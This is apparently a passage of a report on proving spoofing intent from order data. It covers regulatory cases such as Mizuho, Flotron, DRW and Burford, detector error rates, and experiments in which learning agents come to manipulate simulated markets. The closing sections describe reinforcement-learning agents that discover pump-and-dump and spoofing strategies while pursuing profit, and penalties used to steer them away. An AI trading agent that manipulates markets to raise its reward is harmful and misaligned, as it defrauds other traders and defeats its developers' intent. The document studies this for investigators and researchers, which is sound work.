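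Flow Traders' large orders totalled 70,400 lots, an average of exactly 200. Since 200 was the minimum for an order to count as large, every one must have been for 200 lots. Flow Traders therefore matched two of the FCA's features, the low fill rate and the repeated sizes, although nobody in the case accused it of anything. The published figures do not show whether it had small orders on the other side that filled just before it cancelled the large ones, which a spoofing investigation would check next.

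### How the FCA chose the 233 instances

The traders objected that the FCA had found a pattern because it had searched for one. The FCA counted an instance if a large order that was not an iceberg overlapped with a small order on the other side and disappeared shortly after the small order had fully or mostly traded. The threshold for a large order was 250 lots for Urra and Sheth and 200 for Lopez, but the FCA used 200 for everyone when more than one trader was involved.

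Some of the features were therefore bound to appear in every instance. The traders' pattern of cancelling large orders soon after the small ones filled proves little if the FCA left out the occasions when they did not do so. Sheth's barrister called this the "Texas sharpshooter" fallacy, after the man who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the holes. The traders had placed another 124 large orders that did not meet the criteria, and 34 of these had no small order on the other side.

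The objection is valid but limited. The traders placed 465 fully displayed large orders in the two months, and 341 of them (73%) were in the FCA's instances, so the regulator had not picked a few coincidences out of mostly different behaviour. The comparison with other firms avoids the problem because it covers all of Mizuho's large orders. The search also did not require a large order to be away from the best price, or a stalled small order to start trading as soon as the large one appeared.

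Overlap is weaker evidence than the count might suggest, because the traders placed so many small orders. Lopez alone placed 1,139, and the tribunal agreed that some would overlap with his large orders by chance. Still, 83 of his 88 large orders overlapped with a small order from one of the three men, and he entered one of the other five in the same second that a small order on the opposite side filled.

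The FCA had to choose 40 instances in advance for cross-examination. These were not a random sample, though experts for both sides agreed that they were broadly representative. In the 18 instances involving Urra, he cancelled on average 2.5 seconds after the small order filled, compared with 5.3 seconds across all 233 instances. The chosen examples therefore made the link between fills and cancellations look somewhat closer than it was.

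The Upper Tribunal agreed with the FCA that the pattern could support an inference of spoofing, but it also accepted that the pattern "may potentially be consistent" with the strategies the traders described. It therefore examined whether those strategies made sense and whether the traders had behaved as if they were following them.

### Urra and Sheth's explanation

Urra and Sheth said they were looking for hidden demand. Mizuho was a small dealer that saw only a fraction of client business. A client with €50 million of bonds to sell might offer Mizuho €10 million and sell the rest to another dealer, who would then need to sell futures in a hurry. A large bid for futures might tempt that dealer to accept a poor price. If the bid traded, Mizuho would have a profitable position and learn that the client had split its business.

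This theory could explain the overlap between large and small orders. Mizuho would be selling a few futures to hedge its own purchase while bidding for the much larger amount that the other dealer had to sell. Urra had also succeeded at least once, when an order for 450 lots filled on 12 May 2016, shortly before the period in question.

However, most of the large orders corresponded to €40 million to €50 million of bonds, while the client trades that Urra and Sheth identified as possible triggers were mostly for €10 million or less. Sheth linked one order for 500 lots to a request for €1.3 million of bonds, which would have needed a hedge of about two lots. For the theory to explain the order, that client would have had to trade more than €300 million with one other dealer. In another instance, the only request he could find pointed in the opposite direction to his order, and he suggested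 that he might have entered the order by mistake.

The tribunal also thought the method would defeat itself. A large visible bid tends to push the price up, away from the bid. Trading on Eurex is anonymous, so a fill would not have revealed who was on the other side or why. An unfilled order would not have ruled out that the client had split its trade, since the other dealer might have hedged elsewhere or not at all. Although one purpose of the strategy was to gather information, neither man kept a record of which clients he had tested or what he had learned.

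Their timing was hard to explain too. Sheth once waited about 45 seconds after a client's request before entering a large order, then cancelled it within five seconds. On 20 June he entered and cancelled an order to sell 500 lots three times in 40 seconds, each time at the same price. If he had wanted to sell at that price, he could have left the first order in place. The cancellations appeared to follow the progress of Lopez's small orders instead.

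The traders' behaviour was most revealing when a large order was about to trade. At about 17:40 on Friday 10 June, Urra was bidding for 500 lots, and other traders sold him 39. He cancelled the rest less than a second after the selling started, and within half a minute was trying to sell the 39. His barrister suggested that he had wanted one dealer to take the whole order, and that a partial fill meant ordinary traders had reached it. But Urra could not have known who was selling or how much they had left. A dealer with 400 lots to sell would have traded with every better bid first, and might have had only a few dozen lots left to sell to Urra.

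Five minutes later, Urra tried again to sell the 39 lots. He entered a bid for 499 lots and repeatedly moved it towards the best price and away again, while Lopez added a bid for 400. Once nearly all of the 39 lots had sold, Urra and Lopez cancelled their bids 0.135 seconds apart. The tribunal thought Urra's repeated price changes looked like an attempt to put pressure on the market without leaving the bid at the best price long enough to trade.

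### Lopez's explanation

Lopez said he was buying or selling futures in advance so that he could offer clients a good price on the bond trades he expected them to request. The tribunal regarded this as a legitimate strategy in principle. He produced a list of 93 client requests from the two months that would each have needed a hedge of at least 200 lots. The Italian central bank had made 47 of them, always to buy, and the tribunal agreed that their size and direction were predictable.

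The timing of Lopez's large orders did not fit with trading in anticipation of client requests. A dealer who buys 200 lots an hour too early bears the risk of a fall in price until the client appears, and cannot quote competitively to clients who want to trade the other way. Only three of the 93 requests came after 14:00, and none after 17:00. Yet Lopez placed several of his large orders after 17:00, including the bid for 400 lots on that Friday evening. If that bid had traded, he would have had a loss of €112,000 on Monday morning.

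Lopez also never changed his approach, which counted against him. None of his 88 large orders traded, but he did not try a smaller order or an iceberg order to get at least part of the position he said he wanted. Over the same weeks, he bought bonds on his own initiative when he expected clients to want them, so he was willing to act on his predictions. In the rest of his trading, he managed risk in very small steps, and 954 of his 1,139 small orders were for fewer than 20 lots.

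This evidence is more persuasive than a low fill rate alone because it shows how a trader responded to failure. An honest trader may place many orders that do not trade, but will usually try to fix the problem if the trades matter. Sheth did say that he had complained to Urra that the strategy was not working, and had then moved his orders closer to the touch. A frustrated but honest trader might do the same, although moving a large order closer also gives it more influence on other traders.

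### Orders from more than one trader

The traders said they had worked independently and that Lopez's strategy was unrelated to Urra's and Sheth's. The records show them acting together to within fractions of a second. On 22 July Lopez offered 35 lots, and nothing traded for six seconds. Urra then bid for 450 lots and Sheth for 250, at the same price and 0.104 seconds apart. In an earlier instance, Sheth and Lopez both had large sell orders in the book when the price suddenly rose to the level of those orders. The two men cancelled within 0.2 seconds of each other, just when their orders could have traded.

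The traders said they had all been reacting to the same market information. That could explain some of the coincidences, but their strategies had different triggers. Lopez was trying to predict what Mizuho's clients would do next, while Urra and Sheth were looking for dealers who had already traded with a client. The tribunal thought the timing was strong evidence that the men were collaborating. They sat next to each other, so they could have coordinated by speaking.

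Investigators should combine the orders of all of a firm's traders and programs before measuring overlap. If Mizuho had examined each man's orders separately, it would have missed every case where one man placed the small order and another placed the large one.

### The evidence on the other side

Some facts did not fit the FCA's case. The FCA had no explanation for the 34 large orders with no small order opposite them, which otherwise looked like the rest. If the three men had been running a joint scheme, it was also strange that they had given two different explanations for it and left no trace of it in their messages. Mizuho's compliance department had interviewed both Sheth and Urra while Lopez was on holiday, yet nobody produced any communication between them from those weeks.

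The gains were tiny as well. Lopez could have completed one of the small orders, for a single lot, by paying €10 more. The tribunal seriously doubted that anyone would spoof for a few lots, but it noted that the desk needed its hedges to trade quickly. The desk also generally made less than one tick per lot on its bond trades, so saving a tick on the hedge could be worth more than the profit on the bond trade. The traders' bonuses depended partly on their results.

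The delay in bringing the case hurt the defence. The traders first learned the full extent of the allegations more than four years after the trading, and the hearing was more than eight years after it. By then they had no access to bond market data or to the perhaps 2,500 client requests made by phone and chat. Some of that material might have explained why they cancelled particular orders. It would have been less useful for explaining features of the trading that did not depend on conditions at a particular moment, such as Lopez's failure to try a smaller order.

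The tribunal nevertheless found against all three. It cut the FCA's penalties for Urra (£395,500) and Sheth (£100,000) by more than 40% each, but left Lopez's unchanged.

### American cases without a trial

In October 2015, the CFTC filed a civil case against Igor Oystacher and his Chicago firm, 3Red Trading, based on a different order pattern. It alleged that Oystacher displayed large orders on one side of the market, cancelled them, and almost immediately traded in the other direction. After showing large bids, for example, he would allegedly cancel them and sell to the people who had joined him in bidding. A search for overlapping large and small orders, like the FCA's, could miss this pattern because the genuine order may arrive only as the large ones disappear. Investigators should therefore also measure the time between cancelling on one side and trading on the other. Oystacher and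 3Red settled in December 2016 for $2.5 million, so the case never went to trial.

More recent US cases show how a spoofer can make such patterns harder to find. In June 2026 Mingran Wang, a California fund manager, pleaded guilty to securities fraud. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, prosecutors alleged more than 3,000 instances of spoofing between October 2021 and November 2024. The SEC (2026) said in a parallel civil case that Wang had manipulated more than 150 thinly traded American depositary receipts, certificates that represent shares in foreign companies. He made more than $1.3 million.

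Wang allegedly placed his misleading orders through one broker and his genuine orders through another, often in an account in his wife's name. Neither broker could have seen the whole pattern in its own records, so an investigator would have to combine the two sets of orders and establish that one person controlled both. His choice of market also affects the measurements, because on two days in January 2023 he reportedly accounted for all the trading in one of the securities, which left no other trading to compare with his.

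Investigators found notes on Wang's computer, so prosecutors did not have to depend on the order records. According to Sullivan & Cromwell, the notes included advice to "[r]andomize the pattern as much as possible" and to trade less often even if it meant earning less. He also planned to claim that he did not know what spoofing was. Randomizing order sizes would defeat a search for repeated sizes, but it would not hide a pattern of cancelling a large order whenever a small one fills. Wang also told investigators that he had tried "to walk the price up [to] my advantage", according to the SEC.

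The SEC settled its case against Artur Khachatryan in December 2025. Chmiel (2025), in *This Medical Resident's "Fast Trading" Strategy Just Cost Him Over $500K*, reports that he allegedly spoofed thinly traded shares outside normal trading hours for two years. After several brokers restricted or closed his accounts over suspected manipulation, he allegedly used accounts in the names of two relatives. If so, he continued despite clear warnings, which is evidence of his state of mind independent of the orders.

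Khachatryan agreed to give up $373,885 in profits and pay a $112,165 penalty, plus interest, without admitting or denying the allegations. Wang's guilty plea is an admission, but no court had to decide whether his orders would have proved his intent without the notes and the interview. Neither case tested the inference from order flow as thoroughly as the Mizuho hearing, where the traders gave evidence and both sides had experts.

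## When order patterns fail to prove intent

The tribunal could test the Mizuho traders' explanations against their clients' requests, their hedges and the rest of their orders. Burford Capital had no comparable evidence in 2020, when it asked the High Court to make the London Stock Exchange name the people Burford suspected of spoofing its shares. Its expert was confident that the orders showed manipulation, but the data did not identify who had placed them, and Burford lost.

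### Burford and the anonymous order book

Burford's shares fell 18.8% on 6 August 2019 and 46.5% the next day, according to *Burford Capital v London Stock Exchange Group PLC* (2020), a note on the case by the law firm Milbank. Joshua Mitts, a professor at Columbia University, analysed the order book for those two days and found that sellers had repeatedly placed offers and cancelled them soon afterwards. He also found that the price tended to fall most sharply in minutes when sellers cancelled unusually many orders. He concluded that these patterns were strong evidence of manipulation.

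Mr Justice Andrew Baker accepted that Mitts's calculations might well be right, but objected that they could not support his conclusions. According to the High Court of Justice summary, an "inherent weakness" in the analysis was that Mitts had no true control, such as comparable trading known to be honest. He had shown that manipulators could have produced the pattern, but not how often honest sellers produce it when a share price collapses.

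Honest sellers could easily cancel many offers. Suppose a broker's program has to sell 50,000 shares for a client at the best average price it can get, and offers 1,000 at a time. Whenever the market drops, its offer is too high to attract a buyer, so it cancels the offer and enters a lower one. In a steep fall it might do this hundreds of times in a day, even though the broker intends every offer to trade. Someone looking at anonymous data could not tell that each cancelled offer and its replacement came from the same seller.

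Baker also rejected the argument based on the price falls. Cancellations might have caused the falls, but it was equally possible that buyers had disappeared after the short seller's attack, the price had dropped, and sellers had then lowered or withdrawn their offers. The sequence of events would help decide between these accounts. In a spoofing scheme, the price should fall while the false offers are on display, whereas an honest seller cancels after the price has fallen. Totals for each minute cannot show whether the cancellations or the price fall came first.

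The exchange knew who had placed the orders, and its witness used this information to show that specific examples Mitts had given of manipulation were genuine trading. The exchange and the FCA had also each investigated the two days and found no reason to suspect manipulation. ShareSoc's *Slave to the Algorithm*, a critical commentary on the ruling, objects that Burford had to trust the exchange and the regulator instead of getting the data to check whether the suspicious orders came from one place. That is a reasonable complaint about access to evidence, but it does not make the anonymous data more conclusive.

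An investigator with full access could look for signs of honest selling or spoofing. If the seller was honest, the lower offers would trade, the shareholding would shrink, and the client's instruction to sell would predate the orders. A spoofer's account would show large offers that hardly ever traded, along with purchases at the lower prices or an earlier bet that the shares would fall. Running Mitts's analysis on other shares that had collapsed after bad news would also have shown how common the pattern was without spoofing.

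### Flotron's acquittal

Andre Flotron traded precious metals at the Swiss bank UBS for nearly 30 years. US prosecutors accused him of placing large orders to help fill small ones, then cancelling the large ones seconds later. On 25 April 2018, a federal jury in Connecticut acquitted him after a few hours of deliberation.

The jury in Andre Flotron's trial had to decide whether he had conspired to commit commodities fraud, not whether he had spoofed. Prosecutors had also charged him with spoofing and commodities fraud, but the court dismissed those counts before the trial because Connecticut was the wrong place to try them (A&O Shearman, *Connecticut Jury Acquits Former Trader Of Spoofing-Related Charges*, 2018). (The U.S. Department of Justice's official case page, *United States v. Andre Flotron*, lists wire fraud in place of spoofing.) To prove the remaining conspiracy count, prosecutors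 had to show that Flotron had agreed with somebody else to defraud other traders. Histed, Martinez and Bond point out in *Breaking Down The 2nd Criminal Spoofing Trial* (2018) that the jurors may have believed he spoofed and still found no conspiracy.

Besides order data, the prosecution had chats, emails and bank records, which an FBI agent presented. Two of Flotron's former colleagues, Mike Chan and Sergio Soler, also testified in return for agreements not to prosecute them. But prosecutors told the jury that Flotron's own trades were the best evidence of what he did and knew, and said of several hundred examples that "the pattern speaks for itself".

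Flotron's lawyer, Marc Mukasey, called this "prosecution by statistics". He accused the government of picking a few hundred trades out of hundreds of thousands, and said that neither colleague had described an agreement with Flotron to commit fraud. A defence expert testified that Chan had cancelled large orders at twice Flotron's rate, and that Flotron's were filled much more often. One prosecutor dismissed such comparisons as "the days you walk into a bank and don't rob it".

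The prosecutor's reply had some merit, since a trader who spoofs only occasionally may have unremarkable averages. But the prosecutor was assuming that the government had correctly identified when Flotron was spoofing, which was the point in dispute.

Clifford Histed and colleagues, who advise defendants, thought it "highly doubtful" that the government could win a trial on statistics and trading patterns alone. Histed had earlier supervised the investigation of Coscia as a prosecutor. The FCA has since won the Mizuho case largely on order data, but it had to meet only the civil standard of proof.

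In February 2019, Flotron settled a separate civil case, *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Flotron*, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut. The consent order imposed a $100,000 penalty and banned him from trading for a year. It includes findings that he placed large orders intending to cancel them, but he neither admitted nor denied those findings. The order does not contradict the acquittal, because the CFTC did not have to prove a conspiracy and no court tested its evidence at trial.

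### DRW and the bids that did not trade

The CFTC accused the trading firm DRW and its founder, Donald Wilson, of price manipulation under the law before Dodd-Frank. The case is relevant to spoofing because the CFTC drew an inference from orders that had not traded. DRW bid for a futures contract based on interest rate swaps, in which one side pays a fixed interest rate and the other a variable one. The CFTC alleged that the bids created artificial daily settlement prices, which the exchange used to calculate gains and losses on the contract.

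According to the National Law Review, the CFTC relied mainly on DRW's bids being higher than the corresponding rates on swaps that dealers traded privately. DRW answered that the two products were not equivalent. Holders of the futures contract received gains and paid losses in cash every day, while parties to private swaps generally did not. When interest rates rose, a buyer of the contract received cash and could reinvest it at a higher rate. When rates fell, the buyer had to pay but could borrow the money at a lower rate. The contract was therefore worth more to a buyer than a similar private swap.

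Judge Richard Sullivan heard the case without a jury over four days in December 2016 and ruled for DRW in November 2018. He criticized the CFTC's "abject failure to produce evidence – or even a coherent theory" of an artificial price, as quoted in Bracewell's *Bring Out Your Dead!* He also rejected the attempted manipulation claim. According to A&O Shearman, the CFTC's only substantive evidence of intent was that DRW had failed to complete trades during the period, which Sullivan dismissed as a "hindsight observation".

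DRW's explanation fitted its conduct. DRW wanted to buy as many contracts as it could below its own valuation, and all its bids were below that valuation, so it had a reason to welcome a trade. It also left the bids open for long periods, which gave sellers time to accept. Like DRW's bids, Coscia's large orders rarely traded, but his program withdrew them when someone began to fill them. In other cases, an investigator can check how long the orders were available and whether the trader had a prior valuation at which a fill would have been profitable.

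The CFTC's best argument was that DRW had meant to influence the price. According to *Decision in DRW Makes It Even Harder For The CFTC*, Wilson admitted trying to do so and succeeded. But a buyer who thinks a price is too low may expect an honest bid to raise it. Skadden's *Federal District Court Dismisses CFTC Price Manipulation Claims* (2018) explains that Sullivan refused to treat every such attempt as illegitimate, and that his reasoning conflicted with several CFTC settlements. Nikolova reports in *CFTC not to appeal NY Court ruling in market manipulation case* that the CFTC did not appeal. The ruling does little to help a spoofer, because the ban on spoofing does not require an artificial price.

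### Rare offences and false alarms

Order data can also mislead when an analyst compares a trader with thousands of others. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 traders are spoofers, and a test catches 90% of spoofers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest traders. It would flag nine spoofers and about 100 honest traders, so only about 8% of the traders it flags would be spoofers.

In this example, a flagged trader has about a 92% chance of being innocent, even with a 1% false-alarm rate, because honest traders far outnumber spoofers. People commonly mistake the false-alarm rate for the chance that a flagged trader is innocent. The next table shows how much the false-alarm rate matters if the test still catches nine of the ten spoofers.

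| Honest traders wrongly flagged | Number of false alarms | Share of flagged traders who are spoofers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | About 100 | 8% |
| 0.1% | About 10 | 47% |
| 0.01% | About 1 | 90% |

Nobody knows how many traders spoof, so an analyst should repeat the calculation with several plausible figures. If the result is convincing only when spoofing is common, it depends on an assumption the prosecution has not proved.

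A prosecutor can reply that the defendant was not picked at random. For example, a colleague may have reported him, or he may have asked a programmer to keep his large orders from filling. If an investigator could reasonably put the chance that he was a spoofer at one in ten before seeing the test result, a positive result would raise it to about 91%. This reply works only if the earlier suspicion came from evidence that the test does not use. If an exchange noticed the trader because of his cancellation rate, the prosecution cannot count that rate both as grounds for the initial suspicion and as the test result.

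A second test can help. If it also catches 90% of spoofers and wrongly flags 1% of honest traders, and its errors are unrelated to the first test's, about 89% of the traders who fail both will be spoofers. But a firm that fails a test of cancellation rates is also likely to fail a test of fill rates, because both measure much the same behaviour.

### Counting the same evidence repeatedly

The Mizuho traders cancelled 98.5% of their large orders before any part traded, compared with 27.72% for other firms, a ratio of about 3.6. An analyst might conclude that each cancelled order is 3.6 times as likely to come from a spoofer as from an honest trader, then multiply that ratio over ten cancelled orders to get more than 300,000, which sounds like overwhelming proof.

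The multiplication is valid only if the orders are independent, meaning that an honest trader's first nine cancellations don't help predict the tenth. In practice they help a great deal, because traders have different habits. For a firm like Flow Traders, whose large orders never traded in the Mizuho comparison, ten cancellations in a row are normal.

Suppose that spoofers and 5% of honest traders cancel 98.5% of their large orders, while the other honest traders cancel 24%. If each trader places the same number of large orders, the average for honest traders is still about 27.7%. The two calculations give very different results:

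```
If all honest traders cancel at the same rate:

    (0.985 / 0.2772)^10  =  about 320,000

If 5% of honest traders cancel as often as spoofers:

    0.985^10 / (0.05 × 0.985^10 + 0.95 × 0.24^10)  =  about 20
```

In the second calculation, almost every honest trader who cancels ten orders in a row belongs to the 5%. Ten more cancellations would leave the ratio at about 20, because they would not distinguish those traders from spoofers. Repetition helps rule out coincidence, but an honest trader may repeat an honest strategy just as often.

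Multiplying also treats each cancellation as a separate decision, but one jump in the price can make a trader decide to cancel four orders at once. The 98.5% rate also comes from the accused traders, so using it as the rate for spoofers assumes that they were spoofing, which the prosecution has to prove.

Different features of the orders can also overlap. The Upper Tribunal quotes the FCA's argument that the judges could infer abuse from "one or more" listed features, including size and distance from the best price. An order far from the best price is less likely to trade, so counting its distance and its failure to trade as separate proof exaggerates the evidence.

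The prosecutor's best reply is to compare whole trading records. Market-wide data can show how many other firms cancel nearly all their large orders, and whether those firms also have small orders on the other side that fill just before the cancellations. If similar firms seldom show both patterns together, that is evidence against the accused, and it doesn't depend on multiplying the separate probabilities of each pattern. The analyst should choose firms that do the same kind of business, because a market maker and a pension fund have different reasons to cancel orders.

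### Choosing examples because they look suspicious

An active trader's records may contain apparent spoofing by chance. If someone makes 200,000 trades and one in a thousand happens to resemble spoofing, an investigator can find 200 examples. Showing a jury only those examples would make the trader look consistently dishonest. As in the Mizuho case, any feature used to select the examples will appear in all of them.

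*Order and trade data analysis in recent spoofing investigations* (Leonard, Haas and Pegden, 2024) raised this problem before the Mizuho hearing. Leonard and Haas are consultants who support experts in such cases, and Pegden is a lawyer who specialises in regulatory investigations. The FCA's published decision against Urra identified 129 occasions of abuse and described "a sample of 10 occasions", but did not explain how the FCA had chosen either group. The ten could have been a random sample or the strongest examples. Leonard and colleagues found what appeared to be another of the FCA's examples in the exchange's data, but they could not tell from it how typical it was.

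The choice of words can hide the same assumption. The FCA called the orders "genuine" and "misleading" in its early documents, but "small" and "large" by the hearing. The traders objected even to "large" and said their orders were medium-sized. Flotron's large orders were "spoof orders" in his first indictment and "trick orders" in the revised one. Analysts should use neutral labels, since they are trying to establish the purpose of each order.

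A prosecutor can answer the objection by fixing the search criteria in advance and applying them to other traders as well. The prosecutor can also move the times of the accused's small orders by a few minutes in a copy of the data and run the search again. Any matches in the altered data are coincidences, so their number is a rough estimate of how many to expect by chance. The shift should be small enough to keep busy and quiet periods roughly aligned, because both kinds of order may be more common when the market is busy.

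The prosecutor should also disclose the orders that the search left out, which in the Mizuho case were a minority. Features that the investigator did not use to select the orders are even more informative. If the investigator selected orders only by size and timing, a tendency to cancel them once they start to fill is new evidence.

An investigator can also check what an innocent explanation predicts against evidence other than the suspicious pattern. The timing of Lopez's large orders did not fit his explanation, but DRW's bids did fit the explanation it gave.

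### How well detectors work on real data

The same problems affect software that searches for spoofing. Measuring its accuracy requires knowing which real orders were honest, and an exchange's records do not show this. Researchers can use orders from proven cases, but those cover only spoofers who were careless or unlucky enough to get caught. They can insert artificial spoofing into real data, but the software may then learn to recognise the researchers' idea of spoofing. If they label orders with a rule based on size and cancellation time, a high score may show only that the software has learned the rule.

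A single accuracy figure is also a poor measure of a detector. In the example of 10 spoofers among 10,000 traders, software that never flagged anyone would be correct for 99.9% of traders. A useful evaluation reports what share of spoofers the detector catches and what share of its alerts are correct. Fabre and Challet's finding that 31% of large orders could spoof a cryptocurrency market gives neither share.

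The Burford case is a small test on real data, because the exchange could check Mitts's examples. There were too few examples to estimate an error rate for his method, and the exchange was defending itself against Burford's claim. Still, the examples show that an experienced analyst can mistake honest orders for manipulation when the data are anonymous.

Detectors can miss spoofing too. In one example from Flotron's consent order, he was trying to sell one gold futures contract on 1 July 2013 when he entered a bid for 111. The bid increased visible demand by more than 90%, and the single contract sold within 1.2 seconds. He left the large bid in place for about another 30 seconds and cancelled it less than a second after the price fell to within two ticks of it. Software that looked only for cancellations within five seconds of a small fill would have missed this episode. Extending the limit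 to a minute would catch it, but would also flag more honest orders.

A surveillance system can be useful even if it misses some episodes. The two episodes that Eurex noticed at Mizuho were enough to start an investigation, although they would have been weak evidence on their own. An exchange can accept many false alarms at that stage if its staff have time to check them, but a court needs to know why this trader's orders are unlikely to be another one.

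## Experiments in which trading agents learn to manipulate

In the cases so far, a person had decided how to trade, and investigators had to work out why. The developers of a learned agent may have asked only for profit. Researchers have built simulated markets to test whether such an agent starts to spoof when nobody has told it to. Some agents did, but the researchers had chosen which actions the agents could take and how the rest of the market would react. Several of them had also supplied the misleading order. The experiments are therefore better evidence that a learned agent can manipulate a market than of how often one would.

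### Buying to raise the price

Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, studied a simpler scheme than spoofing. Their agent trades one asset over 21 steps, starting and finishing with none of it. It observes the price, the time and its own holding, and chooses how much to buy or sell. There is no order book and there are no other traders. Instead, a formula determines how far each trade moves the price:

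```
price change  =  0.0001 × quantity^0.1  +  random noise
```

The first term is positive for a purchase and negative for a sale. Because the exponent is small, an order 20 times as large moves the price only about 1.35 times as far. An agent can therefore push the price up with 20 small purchases, then sell everything at once without pushing it down nearly as much. Traders call this a pump and dump. Large trades also carry an extra cost, which limits how much the agent can profitably buy.

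At the start of training, the agent bought and sold more or less at random. After 500 practice runs, it bought for 20 steps and sold everything in the last. In 1,000 test runs, its average profit was 0.0005 in the model's units of money, while a similar strategy calculated with full knowledge of the formula made about 0.0013. The agent's profit was statistically significant when the random noise was low or moderate, but not when the researchers set the noise to a level estimated from Microsoft's share price.

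The agent may still have learned despite that last result, since even strategies calculated with full knowledge of the formula had no significant profit at that noise level. Judging by the average and spread of the agent's results, distinguishing its profit from luck would take about 6,000 test runs, not 1,000.

The designers had built much of the scheme into the experiment. They chose a price formula that a trader could exploit and required the agent to finish holding nothing, which forced the final sale. The reward also differed from simple profit. Under the paper's formula, the agent received credit for the price times the quantity of each purchase, less a cost, which encouraged it to buy. When the researchers reversed the sign of that credit, the agent sold first instead.

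However, the agent needed to know very little about the market. For comparison, the researchers used 500 simulated trades to estimate the price formula and then calculated the best strategy from that estimate. This method lost money on average, whereas the agent made a small profit after 500 practice runs. Tsaknaki and colleagues also describe a 2020 experiment by Takanobu Mizuta in which other traders replaced the formula. Mizuta's genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies the most successful of many strategies, found a pump and dump that exploited traders who follow price trends.

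### Agents built on language models

A language model's training text probably describes spoofing, so the model might spoof without any trial and error, or it might refuse to. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) gave two of Anthropic's smaller models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, ordinary trading tasks in a simulated order book. The task was either to buy 40 lots cheaply or to act as a market maker while holding no more than 30 lots.

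Each session lasted 12 minutes, and the model could act once a minute. In some sessions the other quotes moved up when buy orders outweighed sell orders, and down in the opposite case, so a large order could have influenced the price. Surveillance software checked for large or layered orders that the model cancelled after an order on the other side had filled. It found none in 1,680 sessions, and flagged only trades in which a model's new order was filled against its own earlier order.

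These sessions are weak evidence about learned spoofing, because the models received no reward for profit and did not learn from one session to the next. In a separate test, the researchers explained the simulator's rules to Sonnet and asked it to devise a profitable spoofing strategy. It refused in all 240 rounds. The researchers tried only one version of the request, which openly described the scheme. The study did not test training a language model further on trading profit, which a firm could do without mentioning spoofing.

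### How trial and error can lead to spoofing

Suppose a learning agent has the task from the worked example at the start of this report, buying ten lots at 100.00 instead of 100.01. It receives a reward of 10 if its small bid fills, because it saves one cent on each lot, and nothing if it pays 100.01. When it just waits, the bid fills one time in five, so waiting earns an average reward of 2.

A common method called Q-learning keeps an estimate of how much reward each action will eventually bring in each situation. After every action, it adjusts the estimate:

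```
new estimate  =  old estimate
                 + learning rate × (reward + best estimate
                                    for the next situation − old estimate)
```

Early in training the agent tries many actions at random, and at some point it offers 500 lots at 100.02 while its small bid is waiting. The book now looks full of sellers, so another program lowers its price and the small bid fills. With a learning rate of 0.5, and assuming the trick works every time, the estimates change as follows.

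| Attempt | Estimate for entering the large order | Estimate for waiting once the book looks full of sellers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 6.88 | 9.38 |

After the first attempt, only the final wait gets credit, because the reward arrived then. On the second attempt, the large order also gets credit, because it led to a situation that the agent now expects to be profitable. The order's estimated value is already above the 2 that the agent can expect from waiting quietly, so the agent begins to choose it more often, and each success makes that choice more likely.

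The agent can learn to cancel in the same way. If it leaves the 500-lot offer in the book after the small bid fills, the offer will occasionally fill too, and the agent will lose money closing the position. Cancelling avoids those losses. The trained policy enters a large order when a small one is waiting and cancels the large order when the small one fills. Each action is ordinary on its own. Coscia's program followed the same rule, but nobody wrote the rule for this agent.

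### From a ready-made trick to a discovered one

The earliest of these studies, *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015), gave the agent ready-made manipulative actions, so it did not have to discover them. The study represented a trader's progress towards an investment target as moves on two small grids with eight situations in total. A shortage of trading partners blocked one of the moves. The trader could use honest or manipulative actions, and a manipulative action could move the obstacle out of the way. Each move reduced the trader's reward by 1, and reaching the target added 1.

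The model had no order book or other traders, only the assumption that manipulation shifts the obstacle. The researchers calculated the best action in each situation directly. Spoofing was among the best actions in seven of the eight situations, usually tied with an honest one, and in one situation it cut the route to the target from four steps to two. Raising the cost of manipulative actions to 4.53, to represent a fine, left only honest actions among the best. Some manipulative actions remained among the best even when manipulation succeeded only 10% of the time. The model is useful for comparing deterrents, but it cannot show whether an agent would invent spoofing.

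*Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) tested a learning agent that had no ready-made manipulative tactic. The simulated stock market contained 1,000 traders who ignored the order book and relied on their own valuations, and ten fast traders who used the imbalance between buy and sell orders to predict the next price move. The learning agent received a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it held shares, whether selling them would reach its profit target and whether it had open orders. It could buy immediately, place a buy order slightly below the current price, sell its shares, cancel or refresh its open orders, or do nothing. Its reward was the gain or loss when it sold, minus a small charge for each message to the exchange.

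Byrd also trained a restricted agent that could only buy immediately, sell or do nothing. It made about $405 a day. An agent with the full set of actions made $61,764 a day when its buy orders were for 2,500 shares and $120,997 when they were for 1,500.

Byrd concluded that the unrestricted agent had learned to spoof. Its profits came mainly from the ten traders who watched the order book, and a recogniser trained to detect spoofing gave its behaviour an average score of 0.755 on a scale from 0 to 1. A spoofing program that Byrd had written by hand scored 0.842. That program bought shares, displayed large buy orders to raise the price, sold the shares and cancelled the orders.

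Byrd had made the discovery easier, though the agent still had to find the sequence itself. He had already checked that his handwritten spoofing program earned about 94 times as much as an honest one in this market. The agent could observe the facts such a program needed, and its orders reached the exchange far faster than anyone else's.

### Steering the agent away

Byrd then used the recogniser to discourage the agent from spoofing during the agent's training. He had trained the recogniser on 2.6 million sequences of 20 actions, about 3% of them from spoofing programs he had designed. In one version, he reduced the reward for a profitable sale in proportion to the recogniser's score, so if the score was 0.9, a profit of $1,000 counted as $100. In the other, he reduced the agent's chance of choosing an action that would make its recent behaviour look like spoofing.

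| Program | Average recogniser score | Average daily profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten, honest | 0.000 | $517 |
| Handwritten, spoofing | 0.842 | $48,627 |
| Learned, without waiting orders or cancellation | 0.000 | $405 |
| Learned, all actions | 0.755 | $61,764 |
| Learned, with smaller rewards for apparent spoofing | 0.072 | $19,987 |
| Learned, with smaller chances of apparent spoofing | 0.043 | $21,871 |

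Steering reduced the agent's profit by about two-thirds. It also eliminated the unrestricted agent's rare but very large losses, which Byrd thought came from its large orders filling by accident.

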